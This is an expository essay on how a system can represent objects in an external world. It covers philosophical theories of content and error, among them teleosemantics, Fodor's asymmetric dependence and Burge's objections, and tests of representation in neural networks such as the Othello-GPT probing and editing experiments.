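# How a system can represent an object as part of an external world

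## What it means to take something as an object in the world

Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish reacting to a thing from representing it. Representing a thing requires an internal state that is about the thing and can be right or wrong about it. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built on this distinction by asking what must be true of a system for it to "register an object as an object in the world", as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Mitchell traces the question to his book *On the Origin of Objects*. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, reviewed the book as a long search for an account of computation and of the "aboutness" of mental states that would neither assume what it set out to explain nor reduce it to something else.

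Smith held that taking the world to consist of separate, intelligible things is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs". In his view, this work is hidden because adults see a table or a cup without apparent effort. Mitchell concedes that asking what it means to take something as an object makes no sense at first. Early AI programs, which manipulated symbols by rules of logic, took the division of the world into things as given. If a program had a symbol for rooms, its programmer had already divided the world into rooms.

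A thermostat responds reliably to a room, but nothing in it takes anything to be a room. In the older kind, a strip of two metals bends as it cools, closes a circuit and starts the boiler. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the boiler stops, however cold the room is. The strip has still bent as any such strip would at that temperature, though the owner may say that the thermostat got it wrong.

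The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Adams and Maher quote in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, gave two connected reasons why responding differently to different things falls short of recognising them. First, a single response can count equally well as a response to several things. The bend in the strip varies with the temperature of the strip itself, the air beside it and the room, and often with whether somebody has left a window open. Second, recognition can go wrong, whereas a response "is just whatever response it is to whatever is there". Haugeland connected the two by saying that nobody can recognise a thing wrongly unless there is some definite thing to recognise, and that the standard of right and wrong is what makes it definite.

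The candle case can still be called an error. According to a review of Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge regards such attributions to thermostats and plants as possible but trivial, because they add nothing to the explanation of what the device or plant does. A blog report of one of his talks, *Burge on Perception and Representation*, describes a similar case in which someone calibrates a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and marking 0 wherever the mercury settles. It is hard to see what would count as the mercury settling in the wrong place.

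### The plastic scorpion

Adams and Maher tell a story that is useful for defining terms. A man is searching the Arizona desert for a scorpion to set in resin for his bolo tie. He sees what looks like one under a small rock and nets it, but it is a plastic scorpion that a graduate student put there as a prank. Disappointed, he sits down on a larger rock, feels a sharp pain, and realises that a real scorpion has stung him.

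The pattern of light on the man's retina is *proximal*, meaning it is at the surface of the sense organ. The plastic scorpion under the rock is *distal*, meaning it is out in the environment. The prank depends on the fact that a plastic scorpion and a live one can send very similar light to the eye.

A *representation* is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, such as the state that leads the man to swing his net. A representation's *content* is what it attributes to a thing, in this case being a live scorpion. Its *target* is the thing the man applies it to on this occasion, the object under the rock. Its *accuracy condition* is how things must be for it to be correct, whether or not they are that way. Here, the object under the rock must be a live scorpion. The object never met this condition, and the condition did not change when he looked closely.

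Many researchers use "representation" more loosely. In *Use and usability*, a joint survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) doubt that one definition would suit all their fields. They describe a permissive usage, common in machine learning, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This is fine for many purposes, but it is too weak for Smith's question, because a state can carry information about something without being able to misrepresent it.

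Most of what the man's state attributes to the thing under the rock is correct. It is a single, solid, bounded thing with roughly the size, shape and position that he sees it as having. He is right to take it as an object and wrong only about its kind, since it is not a scorpion. Burge would probably assign taking something as an object and taking it as a scorpion to different capacities. On his account, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, one element of a perceptual state singles out a particular thing and another attributes a property or kind to it, but vision proper attributes only a small stock of properties, such as shape and colour. Representing things as pianos or tea cups takes further capacities, and so, presumably, does representing something as a scorpion.

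Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, and Haugeland divided it into original and derived. A secret signal has derived intentionality because it means what two people agreed it would mean. The plastic scorpion's intentionality is also derived, since it depicts scorpions only because of the people who designed it and the people who see it as a model of one. The same is true of the numbers on a thermostat's dial, which are about temperatures. The man's state has original intentionality because it is about the thing under the rock without needing an interpreter. Haugeland argued that some intentionality must be original, because derived intentionality must ultimately come from something whose intentionality is not derived.

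### Signal, registering-as and correctness

The light that reaches the man's eye is a *signal*, a physical state that covaries with the object. Taking the object as a scorpion is *registering-as*, finding the world to contain a certain thing or to be a certain way. *Correctness* depends on whether the thing really is as he takes it to be, and here it is not. Some variations on the story show how one of these can be present without another. In each variation, light from the object reaches his eye.

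| Under the rock | What he takes it as | Is he right? |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic scorpion | A live scorpion | No |
| Live scorpion | A live scorpion | Yes |
| Plastic scorpion | A plastic toy | Yes |
| Live scorpion | Nothing; he does not notice it | Neither right nor wrong |

Suppose a man sees a plastic scorpion under a rock and takes it for a live one. If a live scorpion replaced it, he would be right instead of wrong, yet his brain state could stay the same, and the light reaching his eyes nearly the same. Examining his brain alone would therefore not reveal whether he was right. He would also go from wrong to right if the plastic scorpion stayed and he noticed the seam along its back, because he would then take the same object for something else. So whether there is a scorpion under the rock and whether the man takes there to be one can vary independently.

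A system can be right or wrong about something only if it registers that thing as being a certain way. Consider a man who is thinking about lunch and doesn't notice a live scorpion in plain view. Light from the scorpion reaches his retina, and the receptors there respond normally. He has made no mistake about the scorpion, because he has not taken anything to be any way. He may be careless, and he may get stung, but he has no false representation. If he had searched the ground and concluded that it was clear, he would have registered the ground as free of scorpions, and he would have been wrong. An experimenter who scored only whether he reported the scorpion would count a miss in both cases, though he misrepresents something only in the second.

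An example from Baker and colleagues separates signal from correctness in another way. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and at first she reaches to the left for things on her right. It is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet her internal states carry as much information about their positions as anyone else's, since a flipped image depends on the scene just as strictly as an ordinary one. One therefore can't find her error by measuring the statistical dependence between scene and state, and has to know where she takes the things to be.

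The pain in the second half of Adams and Maher's story is also a signal, because a real scorpion caused it and stings dependably cause such pains. But Adams and Maher point out that it makes no sense to assess the pain as accurate or inaccurate, and Burge agrees about pains and tickles in an interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*. The man then concludes that he has found his scorpion. That conclusion is a separate state with an accuracy condition, since it would have been false if a centipede had been under the rock instead.

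### Two opposite uses of "registration"

Burge and Smith use the word "registration" in nearly opposite senses. In the lecture *Origins of Perception* (2010; Portuguese translation in Barcellos, *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*, 2026), Burge defines information registration as a statistical correlation between a state and something else, perhaps with the added requirements that the thing cause the state and that the connection serve a biological function. Plants register light in this sense, paramecia register chemicals, and a water pump registers the level of the liquid. None of these states has a genuine accuracy condition. The first effects of light on the retina don't have one either, and Burge counts them as registrations but not yet as perceptions, although the visual system has nothing else to start from.

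Smith means more by "registering" than Burge does. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, to register the world is to "find intelligible, conceptualize and categorize" it. The man who overlooks a live scorpion while thinking about lunch registers it in Burge's sense but not in Smith's. "Sensory registration" will refer to Burge's notion and "registering-as" to Smith's.

Burge thinks that perception represents things, accurately or inaccurately, even in creatures without concepts. Smith required much more for a system to register an object as an object. There must be right and wrong for the system, the difference must matter to it, and it must take itself to be a knower. An adult hunting scorpions meets all these conditions, so he is a convenient example but a slightly misleading one, because in an infant, a frog or a neural network, some of the conditions may hold without the others.

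### Understanding, fluency and consciousness

When the man turns the thing over and finds that it is plastic, he concludes that it was a toy all along and that he had been wrong about it, not that a scorpion has changed into a toy. He revises his view of the object but treats the object itself as unchanged. To do this, he has to grasp that his representation is of something that could differ from how he represents it. In what follows, "understanding" means this grasp. Another system might pass from "scorpion" to "toy" as its input changed, without treating both states as concerning a single thing or the earlier one as a mistake. In a single episode, that system and the man could behave identically.

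Philosophers dispute whether representing an object already requires understanding in this sense. Adams and Maher cite Gareth Evans, who thought that genuine perceptual representation involves distinguishing an experience, which is an event in the subject's biography, from the part of the world it is an experience of. P. F. Strawson held a similar view. Burge replies that such requirements over-intellectualise perception and would deny it to young children and animals. If he is right, a creature can represent a scorpion, and misrepresent a toy as one, without any idea that its representations might be wrong. Using "understanding" as a synonym for "representation" would settle this dispute by definition.

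Speech can be evidence of understanding, sometimes very good evidence, but a creature can have either without the other. Mitchell lists conversation among the feats of what Smith called reckoning, the calculative power that he contrasted with judgment. In her opinion, present-day chatbots can talk about their beliefs without having any. Their talk alone can't confirm or refute this. A system could produce the sentence "appearances can deceive" on every suitable occasion while nothing in it marked the difference between how a thing appeared and how it was. The man with the net, by contrast, shows understanding without saying anything.

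Understanding is also different from consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be in a state. In the 2014 interview, Burge says that the purely qualitative side of experience represents nothing in itself. He suggests that two people might both see a fire engine as red even if red looked different to each of them. What they see it as depends mainly on patterns of causal relations with the environment, while the quality of the experience depends mainly on the brain. Philosophers who think that only conscious states can really be about anything will resist this separation, but they need an argument for doing so, because accuracy conditions and felt qualities are different by definition. Evidence that a system represents objects is not by itself evidence that it feels anything, and a system may represent objects even if there is no evidence that it feels.

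Smith's single question therefore covers several abilities. A system needs states that can misrepresent things, and it must separate an object from the object's changing effects on its senses. It must single out one thing among others, follow it as it moves, and keep representing it when it is out of reach. It must also distinguish what happens in the world from what it does or imagines. Smith would add that it must hold itself to getting the object right. If a system learns mainly from text, another question is whether its words refer to things in the world. Anyone studying another system also has to work out from the outside which of these abilities it has.

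## How an internal state comes to have a content it can get wrong

Covariation alone doesn't determine what an internal state represents. Suppose that a cell in a frog's visual system fires when flies go past, and that an experimenter counts 100 firings. Flies caused 90 of them. The other ten happened when she pulled a small black pellet past the frog on a thread, and the frog snapped at it just as it snaps at flies. These counts are consistent with the firing meaning "fly", in which case the frog was wrong ten times, but also with it meaning "fly or pellet", in which case the frog has never been wrong.

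### Why information leaves no room for error

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the covariation idea its strictest form. On his analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets it out, a signal r carries the information that p only if p is the case and

P(p | r) = 1,

assuming that certain background conditions hold. For the frog, P(fly | firing) is 0.9. The firing therefore does not carry the information that a fly is present, even on the 90 occasions when one is. P(fly or pellet | firing) is 1, so the firing does carry the information that a fly or a pellet is present, and that was true all 100 times.

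No choice of probabilities would let a signal r carry false information that p. For the information to be false, r would have to occur without p. But if r can occur without p under the background conditions, the probability of p given r is below 1, so r does not carry the information that p. Dretske accepted this and concluded that information and representation must be different things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the *disjunction problem*. Whenever something seems to trigger a state by mistake, one can add that thing to the state's content with an "or", and the state no longer counts as mistaken. A theory of content has to explain why adding it is wrong.

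Lowering the threshold to 0.9 allows the firing to carry the information that a fly is present, but it doesn't rule out other contents. The firing also carries the information that a small dark thing is moving nearby and that a dark patch is sliding across the retina, since both are true at every firing. In *Perceptual Experience*, Hill (2022) describes a still looser notion, on which a signal carries information about whatever it makes significantly more probable. Suppose a fly is in view 1% of the time and a pellet 0.1% of the time. If a firing raises these probabilities to 90% and 10%, it carries information about both. The same problem arises with real neurons. Baker and colleagues point out that a so-called edge detector in the visual cortex correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture.

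One could define the state's content as only what triggers it in good conditions, such as bright light and a short distance. This excludes some mistaken triggers, but the pellet and the patch on the retina both fire the cell even in perfect light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports a further objection from Fodor. Even if a state means "dog" in good light, one needs a reason to think that it still means "dog" at dusk, when foxes trigger it too, rather than "dog or fox".

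### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own repair was to rank the causes. On his theory, a state means "fly" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that flies cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because flies do, while flies would go on causing it without the others.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

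The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food already did, but nobody wants to say that salivation means "food".

The theory works well for a person who mistakes a pellet for a fly. If flies stopped making her think "fly", pellets would stop too, because they do so only by looking like flies. But she could learn to spot pellets and still recognise flies. So her thought means "fly", and it is wrong when a pellet causes it.

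For the frog, the theory seems to give a different answer. If someone painted every fly white, flies would stop firing the cell, but black pellets would still fire it. The cell's connections to flies and pellets apparently depend on its connection to small dark moving things. If so, the cell represents such things, and the frog was right all 100 times. The same reasoning extends to the retina. A dark patch there would fire the cell whatever had produced it, so the theory has trouble explaining how the cell could represent anything in the outside world.

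The theory also has to explain why such dependences exist. A firing is a physical event with many possible causes, and some of them, such as a well-placed electrode, would produce it even if flies did not. In the woman's case, the pellets' effect depends on that of flies because she mistakes pellets for flies. But this explanation assumes that her thought is already about flies, which the theory was supposed to explain. Several critics have raised this objection, and it is probably the most damaging one, because answering it would require a second theory.

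### Selected functions

Hearts and kidneys can fail to perform their functions, even though no one decided what those functions are. Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain representational error in terms of this kind of failure. Their approach is known as *teleosemantics*, and most versions of it identify a thing's function with the effect that explains why selection favoured things of its type. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of salivary glands, which have the function of secreting saliva because selection favoured them for doing so. A damaged gland that secretes nothing still has that function.

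Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the frog's cell has the function of indicating flies, it failed ten times. But he saw that a state's function can be as hard to determine as the information it carries. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

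Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature's internal state has determinate content only if the creature can learn new ways to detect the same distant thing. His reason was that, with such learning, no fixed list of nearer stimuli covers everything the state responds to. This condition would deny determinate content to innate perception, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

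Millikan looked at what uses a state as well as what produces it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it produces a signal, and the beavers that dive for cover are the signal's consumers. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. On this account, a signal's content is whatever it had to correspond to for ancestral consumers to do their job in the usual way. The tongue machinery's job is to get food, and light and retinal images don't nourish a frog, so the firing means that there is frog food at that place and time. Firing at the ten pellets is an error because they are inedible, not because they aren't flies.

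The signal also doesn't have to be reliable. Beavers often slap their tails when there is no danger, but the slap still means danger if diving helped them in the past when there was danger.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates a counterintuitive consequence of Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that the place is free of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and replies that creatures must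 be able to represent properties that cannot act on their senses, since otherwise no tortoise could represent anything as food.

Karen Neander's version gives the more natural answer about the kimu. On her theory, a sensory state represents what the system was selected for responding to, and selection can only favour a sensitivity that the system's ancestors had. Kimu eyes respond to red and not to the absence of snorfs, so the state they produce represents red. To avoid implying that the state represents only the stimulation of the retina, Neander adds that the system responds to the nearer stimulus as a means of responding to the farther one, and not the other way round.

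Frogs' eyes can't detect nutrition, so on this theory the firing means that something small, dark and moving is there, and the frog was right about the pellets. But frogs can still be wrong, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a relay structure in the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own legs. Critics object that the causal requirement is too strict, because visual systems also use cues that are only statistically related to distance to estimate it.

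### What the frog gets wrong

These theories disagree about when the frog makes a mistake, and others propose different contents. Manolo Martínez, for example, argues that the content is the natural kind that explains why being dark, small and nutritious occur together, which is roughly "fly".

| Content of the firing | Black pellet | Edible beetle, small and dark | Experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
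| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Frog food (Millikan) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A fly (Martínez) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Hill thinks that Neander and Millikan can both be right. The frog's cell has the function of carrying causal information about small dark moving things, and by doing this it also serves a second function, carrying probabilistic information about food. A researcher studying how the visual system works will use the first content, and an ecologist will use the second. Hill rejects "flying insect" as a content because it is neither what triggers the cell nor what the frog needs.

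This is a sensible account of scientific practice, but it allows two answers to the question of whether the frog was wrong about the pellet. Others, including Karl Bergman, accept that the content of a frog's state is somewhat indeterminate but deny that the same holds for human beliefs. They may be right about frogs. If a frog learned to ignore pellets after swallowing a few but still snapped at flies, we would have better reason to say it had been wrong about the pellets, and that reason would come from its own learning rather than from its ancestors.

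### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's theory allows for that kind of reason. He starts from outcomes that a system produces *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome. An outcome that meets both requirements is a *task function*, and deliberate design can supply one too. In a reply to critics, Shea proposes that task functions determine which behaviours count as the successes that correct representation is meant to explain. An internal state represents the condition whose relation to it helps to explain how the system achieves those successes.

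Suppose a cell in a frog fires at 90 flies and ten pellets. In the wild, the firing's correlation with food explains how the frog gets food, so firing at the ten pellets is an error. Now suppose a keeper gives the frog a mealworm whenever it snaps at a pellet, and this feedback keeps the habit going. The correlation with pellets now helps to explain the frog's success, so snapping at one is no longer a mistake, even if the cell still fires at 90 flies and ten pellets.

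Since the theory fixes content much as Millikan's does, it may share her difficulty with contents that are too specific. An infected fly doesn't nourish a frog, so one may ask why the firing doesn't mean "uninfected food". The theory's requirement is also easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light is already minimally robust, though one that responds only to temperature is not.

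### Maps, and using the wrong one

Besides correlation, Shea allows internal states to relate to the world by *structural correspondence*, in which relations among the states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Millikan uses the example of the honey bee's dance, in which the direction and length of the waggling run vary with the direction and distance of the nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. A dance that no bee has performed before still has a content, because the same rule covers it. A dance can also be nearly right, which is hard to make sense of for a cell that either fires or doesn't.

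Correspondence alone is not enough for representation, because correspondences are easy to find. The dots on a map of ten villages correspond to the villages, but one can also find relations among ten coins in a drawer that match the dots equally well. Shea therefore requires that the system actually exploit the correspondence. A single frog cell has almost no structure to exploit. A sheet of such cells, each responding to its own patch of the visual field, could mirror the layout of the scene and so represent where something is, but this would not settle whether that thing is a fly or a pellet.

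Huh and colleagues found that larger neural networks are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reply that two systems can share a structure even if nothing determines what that structure is about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who later corrected for chance matches, which are more likely with larger models, and found that much of the reported agreement between models disappeared.

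In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins kept structure as the source of a representation's content, but he argued that the function of the mechanism that applies the representation determines its target. Error is a mismatch between the two. If a driver in Brno steers by an accurate map of Prague, the map's content is the layout of Prague and its target is the layout of Brno. Because content depends on structure, using the map wrongly can't change what it is a map of. A theory that derives content from use, by contrast, must explain why a misuse isn't simply another use.

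In the frog's case, the target is whatever is moving at a certain place. A pellet there produces a mismatch if the content is "fly", but not if it is "fly or pellet". Cummins's distinction between target and content explains what an error is, but it leaves the disjunction problem to the theory of content. His own theory bases content on structural correspondence, and a single cell has little structure. The theory also needs the correspondence to be unique, or nearly so, and he cannot appeal to how the representation is used to make it unique without giving up the distinction.

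### Burge's objection from practical success

Tyler Burge thinks that teleosemantics confuses representational error with failure of biological function. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he sees a "root mismatch" between the two. An animal's response is what helps it survive, and when an accurate perception contributes to survival, "it is not the accuracy per se that makes the contribution". An animal may even do better with a predator detector that fires too often.

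Suppose that a predator causes five of every 100 rustles a rabbit hears, that running away uses one unit of energy, and that staying put when there is a predator harms the rabbit as much as losing 100 units. Over 100 rustles, a rabbit that always runs loses 100 units, and one that never runs loses the equivalent of 500. Selection will favour the rabbit that always runs, even though 95 of its 100 alarms are false.

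Teleosemantics can account for this rabbit's false alarms. On Millikan's theory, the alarm's content comes from the five occasions when running saved the rabbit from a predator, so the other 95 alarms are misrepresentations, even if the overall policy is good. Millikan never claimed that every error must do harm or that a good detector must usually be right.

Burge's example is harder for teleosemantics because even the false alarms benefit the animal, by making it stronger and more agile. A defender can reply that the alarm has two useful effects, exercise and escape, and that only escape gives the alarm its content because only escape depends on a predator being present. But suppose that the predators die out and exercise alone keeps the alarm in the population. If recent selection fixes functions, as many teleosemanticists hold, the alarm eventually stops meaning "predator" even though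 nothing in the animal's eyes or brain has changed. Burge can say that this is the wrong result for a science of perception, which should explain how stimulation produces accurate and inaccurate states. The false alarms show that teleosemantics must derive accuracy from a carefully chosen part of an animal's practical success, but they don't refute the theory.

Burge also objects that these theories attribute representations to bacteria and plants, where representations explain nothing. Some teleosemanticists accept that bacteria have representations. Peter Schulte instead adds Burge's own requirement of perceptual constancy, which a later section examines.

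### Content without an evolutionary history

Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, *Swampman*, talks as Davidson did but has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing. If functions come from history, his states have no functions, and on standard teleosemantics he has no beliefs or perceptions. Many people find this conclusion absurd. Defenders reply that intuitions about such a strange case are a poor guide to what content is, just as someone in 1700 might have thought that water could be something other than H2O, and that intuition would have been a poor guide to what water is.

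Like Swampman, a trained neural network has no evolutionary past, but it does have a history of training. Shea holds that even Swampman would begin to acquire content once he had interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results, and Landau and Keren suggest that language models could acquire it the same way. Millikan also allows individual learning to shape producers and consumers, so her theory can apply if the network has parts that play those roles. Neander's theory can apply to a network with sensors if training counts as selection for responding to things. Fodor's theory and Cummins's account of content need no history, though Cummins needs functions to fix targets.

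Two of the main theories that define function without history are no better suited to machines than theories that rely on it. Bence Nanay ties function to an organism's fitness, and Gualtiero Piccinini ties it to biological goals such as survival and reproduction. An image classifier has no fitness or biological goals.

Whether training gives a network's state the content "fly" depends on what the feedback rewards. Take a classifier whose training images show flies and black pellets. If both have the label "fly", a unit that responds to both lowers the error as much as one that responds only to flies, and nothing in the training favours the narrower content. If they have different labels, the training penalises a response to pellets, and the unit's correlation with flies in particular helps to explain the network's success.

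Learned content is hard to determine when no pellet appears during training. Fodor objected that a pellet would have triggered the state too, had one been shown, so one might as well say that the network learned "fly or pellet". Adding that the trainer meant it to learn "fly" would make the content derived from the trainer's intentions. Shea can answer that flies, not pellets, were present when the network succeeded. But small dark shapes were present too, and a history in which flies and small dark shapes always occur together can't favour one over the other.

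Training would therefore have to include look-alikes that are not flies, and the feedback would have to depend on whether the object is a fly. Even then, an image classifier's feedback depends on labels. If the annotators regularly label a certain hoverfly as a wasp, a network that identifies the insect correctly is penalized, so training selects for agreement with the annotators. The feedback for a robot that had to catch the flies would depend on the flies themselves. In either case, the state must also contribute to the success that training rewards, and checking this requires tests on the network's internal workings.

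## How to establish that a neural network represents something

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them at will, which nobody can do with a frog's brain. They still have to work out what, if anything, the numbers represent. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and looked for ways to test them. A pattern of activity in a network represents a property if:

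1. The activity carries information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
3. The activity can misrepresent the property.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they define it.

The best-known experiments of this kind concern Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. The training data were 20 million lists of random legal moves, written in a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square where a player can put a disc. The researchers trained the network to continue each list with a legal move, but never gave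 it a board or any rules.

On new games, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network can't have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The network might have been keeping track of the board, but it might instead have learned a great many correlations between moves.

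### Reading the board from the activity

To test the first condition, researchers train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the property from the network's activity. Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT on many games, recorded its activity after each move, and labelled each recording to show which squares were black, white or empty. They trained probes on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

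A probe's success sets a minimum on how much information the activity carries. The information that activity h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before one looks at the activity and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose that a square is black, white and empty equally often, so that H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 1.38 bits about the square. A probe that fails proves much less, since a different probe might succeed.

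A linear probe, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the network's activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer of Othello-GPT. A nonlinear probe got fewer than 2% wrong at the best layer. However, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could reconstruct the board itself from traces of the moves. As a control, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and it got about 26% wrong. Training the network had therefore made the board much easier to read from its activity.

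The control doesn't show that the network does anything with this information. More generally, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that researchers have taken a good probe score as a sign of several things, including the quality of a representation and how easily information can be extracted from it, but that it is less obvious what they can infer from such a score.

### Changing the activity

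Li and colleagues tested the second condition by editing the network's activity. For example, if square E6 held a white disc, they adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe's output for E6 changed to black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, counting both missing and extra moves. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same edited boards.

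The network made only 0.06 errors per position when the test was repeated with boards that no legal game could produce. This matters because the earlier edits might have worked by making the activity look as if it had come from a different list of legal moves, and no such list leads to these boards.

The linear probe failed because of the labels the researchers chose. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning discs that belong to the player whose turn it is and discs that belong to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white. The activity that marks a disc as "mine" corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so no fixed set of weights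 can identify the black discs on both. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer. The network made 0.10 errors per position after this edit, compared with 2.72 without it.

Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves in a layer before the one where the full board became readable. It seems to have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in late positions changed its predictions as expected, with about 0.11 errors per position. Evidently, a network can use a representation without relying on it alone.

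Harding's own test for use removes information instead of replacing it. If the network uses the information, removing it should make performance worse. But the same activity usually carries information about several properties. A language model choosing between "wave" and "waves" in "The man with the children ___ at us" may need information about both which nouns are plural and how the sentence is structured. An edit meant to remove the first kind could damage the second, and the model would then do worse whether or not it used the first. This is less of a worry for the Othello edits, because random damage would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular altered board.

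Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99%, and learned very similar board features. The original result therefore extends beyond one small network. The agreement between models is evidence that they contain information about the board, but not that each model uses it.

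### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing can also test a claim about a whole series of steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple algorithm would check whether the first pair matches (call the result B₁), then check the second pair (B₂), and answer yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

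Suppose that a network sees two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one, and answers no. A researcher who thinks she has found the activity that holds B₂ can copy that activity from another run, in which the faces matched, and paste it into this one. If she is right, the network will now answer yes. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if all such interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts. In symbols,

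τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of individual neurons in a trained network corresponded to B₁ or B₂. The match appeared once researchers rotated the space of activity, so that each variable corresponded to directions in it and not to particular neurons.

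The test is uninformative if researchers may use any translation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that any network that solves a task and meets a few mild conditions would then implement every algorithm for that task. One remedy is to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether the match predicts behaviour on new inputs. If the activity for B₂ stands for sameness, the match should also hold for a pair of arrows that wasn't used to find it.

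### When the activity is wrong

Harding counts an activity as incorrect if the rest of the network, handling it in the usual way, treats the input as having a property that it lacks. This happens in Othello-GPT when experimenters edit its activity. The moves have put a white disc on E6, but the edited activity indicates a black one, and the network predicts moves as if the disc were black. This satisfies the third condition, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible. But errors that the network makes on its own would be more convincing, because the experimenters caused this one.

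Even then, the disjunction problem returns. Suppose that a network treats one odd pair of mismatched faces as matching. We could say that the network misrepresented the pair, or that B₂ stands for "matching, or that odd pair" and the network was correct. The second description fits the network's behaviour perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons to prefer the first: it is simpler, it may predict more, and the larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it.

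*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, on the ground that attributing a network's successes to representation and its failures to misrepresentation doesn't by itself explain either. This objection is fair when researchers apply those labels after seeing the result, but it is weaker if they can predict from the network's activity which mistake it will make.

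### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can predict well without representing the state of its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the grid, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

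Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, though the difference may appear only several moves later.

Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and probes seemed to find the taxi's current location in the networks' activity. But the networks failed tests on longer continuations of the routes. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes the networks generated, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks' performance also broke down when the researchers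 forced the taxi to make detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

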